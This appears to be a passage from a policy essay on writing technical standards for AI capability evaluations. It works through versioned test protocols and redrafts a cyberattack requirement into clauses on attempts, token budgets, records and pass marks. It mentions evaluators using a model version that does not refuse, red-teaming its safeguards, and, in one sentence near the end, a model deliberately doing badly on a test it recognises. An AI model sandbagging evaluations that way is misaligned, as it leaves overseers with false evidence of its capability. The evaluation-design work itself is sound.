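Evaluators could check their set-up with a reference model. Suppose earlier work showed that an older model reaches the central server in 30% of attempts. A competent team that gives it ten attempts has a 97% chance of seeing at least one success. If the team sees none, it has to fix its set-up before it can count any failures by the new model. This check would catch a missing program or a badly written prompt, but it wouldn't prove that the team had found the best way to use the new model, which may need different tools.

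### Updating the test separately

The requirement "The developer shall evaluate the model under Protocol P" could stay the same for ten years, while the group that maintains Protocol P builds a harder network whenever models master the old one. The main advantage is speed. Vanschoren suggests updating safety benchmarks about every six months and having a group of experts from several disciplines develop and validate new ones. An ISO project can take 36 months to reach the approval stage, and a benchmark on this schedule would be updated six times in that period.

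NIST's AI 800-2 is an obvious candidate for the separate document. It covers choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released an initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 wouldn't work as Protocol P, but it is more promising as a source for a protocol's planning and reporting sections. NIST describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary, and an assessor needs definite requirements. The draft covers automated benchmarks in general, so the committee would still have to supply the practice network, the computing budget and the pass mark. NIST also says that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective, though they may be particularly useful to organisations with little time or expertise.

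The International Network's July 2026 guidance builds on AI 800-2, but it leaves out studies of human uplift and largely leaves out evaluations of AI agents. These slow evaluations would be the hardest for a safety standard to cover. The guidance also leaves open whether evaluations that use less computing power are good practice, so a committee couldn't cite it to justify a less compute-intensive version of a test. NIST is also preparing a broader framework for AI testing, which it wants to integrate with current and future ISO/IEC testing standards. A specific protocol for network attacks could eventually fit into that framework.

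The main objection, which applies to any undated reference, is that the maintainers of Protocol P could weaken the requirement without a vote by the national bodies, or make it stricter while a developer is halfway through an evaluation.

Version numbers partly solve this problem. The International Network recommends numbering evaluations so that a major version marks a significant change in design, a minor version marks an addition or adjustment, and a patch fixes a bug. A standard could refer to version 1 and accept its patches and minor updates, but require the committee's approval for version 2. Before approving it, the committee could require results from both versions on the same few models to see whether the new test is harder or easier. This arrangement falls between the dated and undated references in the ISO/IEC Directives, so the committee might have to issue a short amendment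 for each update instead. The committee should check even bug fixes, because a faulty test can change a score substantially.

### Publishing provisionally, or waiting

A Technical Specification lets a committee publish requirements while the methods are still developing. The EU chose a similarly provisional instrument, a code of practice, for general-purpose models. Under the code, adherence isn't conclusive evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act, and developers may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same provisions.

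People disagree about whether even this is too early. Microsoft argued during the drafting of the Code that the science of evaluation was too young for some of its provisions. NIST likewise wrote in 2026 that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations were "only beginning to emerge". When it published an outline for a standard on AI testing in 2025, it asked readers to point out anything "not ready for standardization". OpenAI's reversal on SWE-bench Pro supports this caution. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a standard that named it in spring would have needed correction by summer.

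The argument against waiting is that the AI Act already requires developers to evaluate their models, even if no standard does. Without common methods, each developer chooses its own, and outsiders can't compare the results. Vanschoren sees an urgent need for better and more standardised safety benchmarks, partly because developers' own safety frameworks aren't based on common standards. Waiting also takes longer than it seems, because the committee still has to write the standard afterwards. If it waits two years for better methods and then takes three years to write, it will publish the standard five years from now.

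Much of the disagreement disappears if the committee treats the parts of an evaluation separately. It already knows enough to require a record of every attempt, a fixed number of runs and a separate set of final tasks, and these practices will still make sense if the benchmarks change. The committee knows much less about which score on which network should stop a release, so there is a strong case for waiting to set permanent pass marks.

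A provisional text can also become permanent because nobody wants to reopen it, a problem an expiry date would deal with. Developers can ignore the text too, since a Technical Specification isn't a harmonised standard and following it gives no presumption of conformity. This limited legal force is partly deliberate, because the committee wants to see whether the methods work before a law gives them more weight.

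### Redrafting a requirement on cyberattacks

Suppose somebody proposes the following requirement to a committee that is writing a Technical Specification:

"The model shall not be able to assist a serious cyberattack."

The requirement meets some of the admission rules. It describes what the model does and leaves the design open, doesn't repeat an existing standard, and doesn't specify who should assess the model. But it isn't verifiable, because it sets no limit for "serious" or "not be able to". If read as a claim about reliability, it also lacks a known test that gives a result in a reasonably short time.

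The word "assist" is also ambiguous. A model that explains how a firewall works gives an attacker some help, as a textbook does. Two assessors could easily disagree about how much help counts as assisting. On a strict reading, perhaps no useful model could conform, which would make it hard to satisfy W3C's condition that somebody must already have met a criterion.

The committee could replace the sentence with six clauses. The numbers are illustrative, and "Protocol P" is a separate document that the committee would still have to write.

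1. Trigger. Before it releases a model, an update or a new tool for the model, the developer shall run the screening test in Protocol P, version 1. If the model scores 50% or more, or if the random draw in the protocol selects it, the developer shall have evaluators carry out clauses 2 and 3.
2. Protocol. The evaluators shall use the practice network, hacking tools and scoring rules in Protocol P, version 1, and a version of the model that does not refuse the task.
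3. Minimum effort. The evaluators shall spend at least 60 person-days improving the set-up, and shall show that the reference model reaches the central server at least once in ten attempts. They shall then fix the set-up and give the new model 124 attempts, each with a budget of 200 million tokens.
4. Record. The developer shall record the model version, the settings, the hours worked and the outcome of every attempt, including those that crashed. It shall keep these records and the full transcripts for ten years after release.
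5. Decision rule. If the model reaches the central server in three or more of the 124 attempts, the developer shall add safeguards before release. The evaluators shall then spend at least another 60 person-days trying to get round the safeguards and make another 124 attempts. The developer shall not release the model if three or more of these succeed.
6. Re-evaluation. The result expires six months after the last attempt. If the model is still on the market, the developer shall have evaluators repeat the evaluation before that date, using the latest minor update of Protocol P, version 1.

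Some of the numbers have precedents in the Code of Practice. Under the Code, developers keep certain documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market and normally update their reports on their most capable models every six months. With a limit of two successes in 124 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 5% has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Five evaluators could do 60 person-days of work in 12 business days. The 124 attempts, each lasting 20 hours, would take 11 days if ten ran at once, and the evaluators might need another week to read transcripts and write the report. Together, these steps would take about five weeks. At the reported price of earlier runs on AISI's network, the computing would cost about $20,000, or $100,000 for a model whose tokens cost five times as much. The second set of attempts in clause 5 would add several weeks unless another team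 prepared it in parallel.

Many leading models would need that second set. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have each completed an attack on AISI's network in at least three of ten attempts. A model with a 30% success rate on Protocol P's network would succeed in about 37 of 124 attempts. For such models, the release decision would depend on the safeguards.

The redraft does better against the same rules, with some reservations:

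| Admission rule | Result for the redraft |
|---|---|
| Assessors can verify the requirement | Mostly met. They can count attempts and successes and inspect the records, although logged hours are easier to falsify than transcripts |
| The test is reasonably quick | Met on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, the committee has to decide whether five weeks is short enough |
| Different testers get the same result | Not yet known. At least two teams need to try the protocol on the same model |
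| It repeats no existing requirement | Met, if clause 4 refers to existing rules on test records and adds only the details for AI |
| Performance comes before design | Partly met. Clause 5 limits what the model may do, while the other clauses mainly regulate the evaluation |
| It leaves open who assesses the model | Met. The evaluators may work for the developer or for somebody else |
| Somebody can already meet it | Met for weaker models, and unknown for leading models with safeguards |

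The committee should establish before publication whether the protocol gives consistent results. Under the ISO/IEC rules, it could put the project on hold while several laboratories tried the protocol. If they reached different verdicts, the committee would have to specify the set-up more closely, which might leave evaluators less freedom to draw out a model's best performance.

The redraft also covers much less than the original sentence. A model might fail to reach the central server and still write convincing fraudulent emails, find an unknown flaw in a phone, or attack industrial equipment. The committee could add a protocol for each, but evaluators are scarce and every new test would take more of their time. Even in the network attack, criminals could use far more than 200 million tokens or combine several models. A model that recognised the test might also do badly on purpose.

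The redraft's largest omission is the word "assist". It covers only attacks that the model carries out alone, while the original requirement also covered a person who does the difficult parts and asks the model for help with the rest. Measuring how much the model helps such a person requires a trial with human participants, and few developers could complete one before every release. The committee could require a trial every two years and a new one whenever screening scores rise by a set amount. Between trials, the standard would rely on results from older models.
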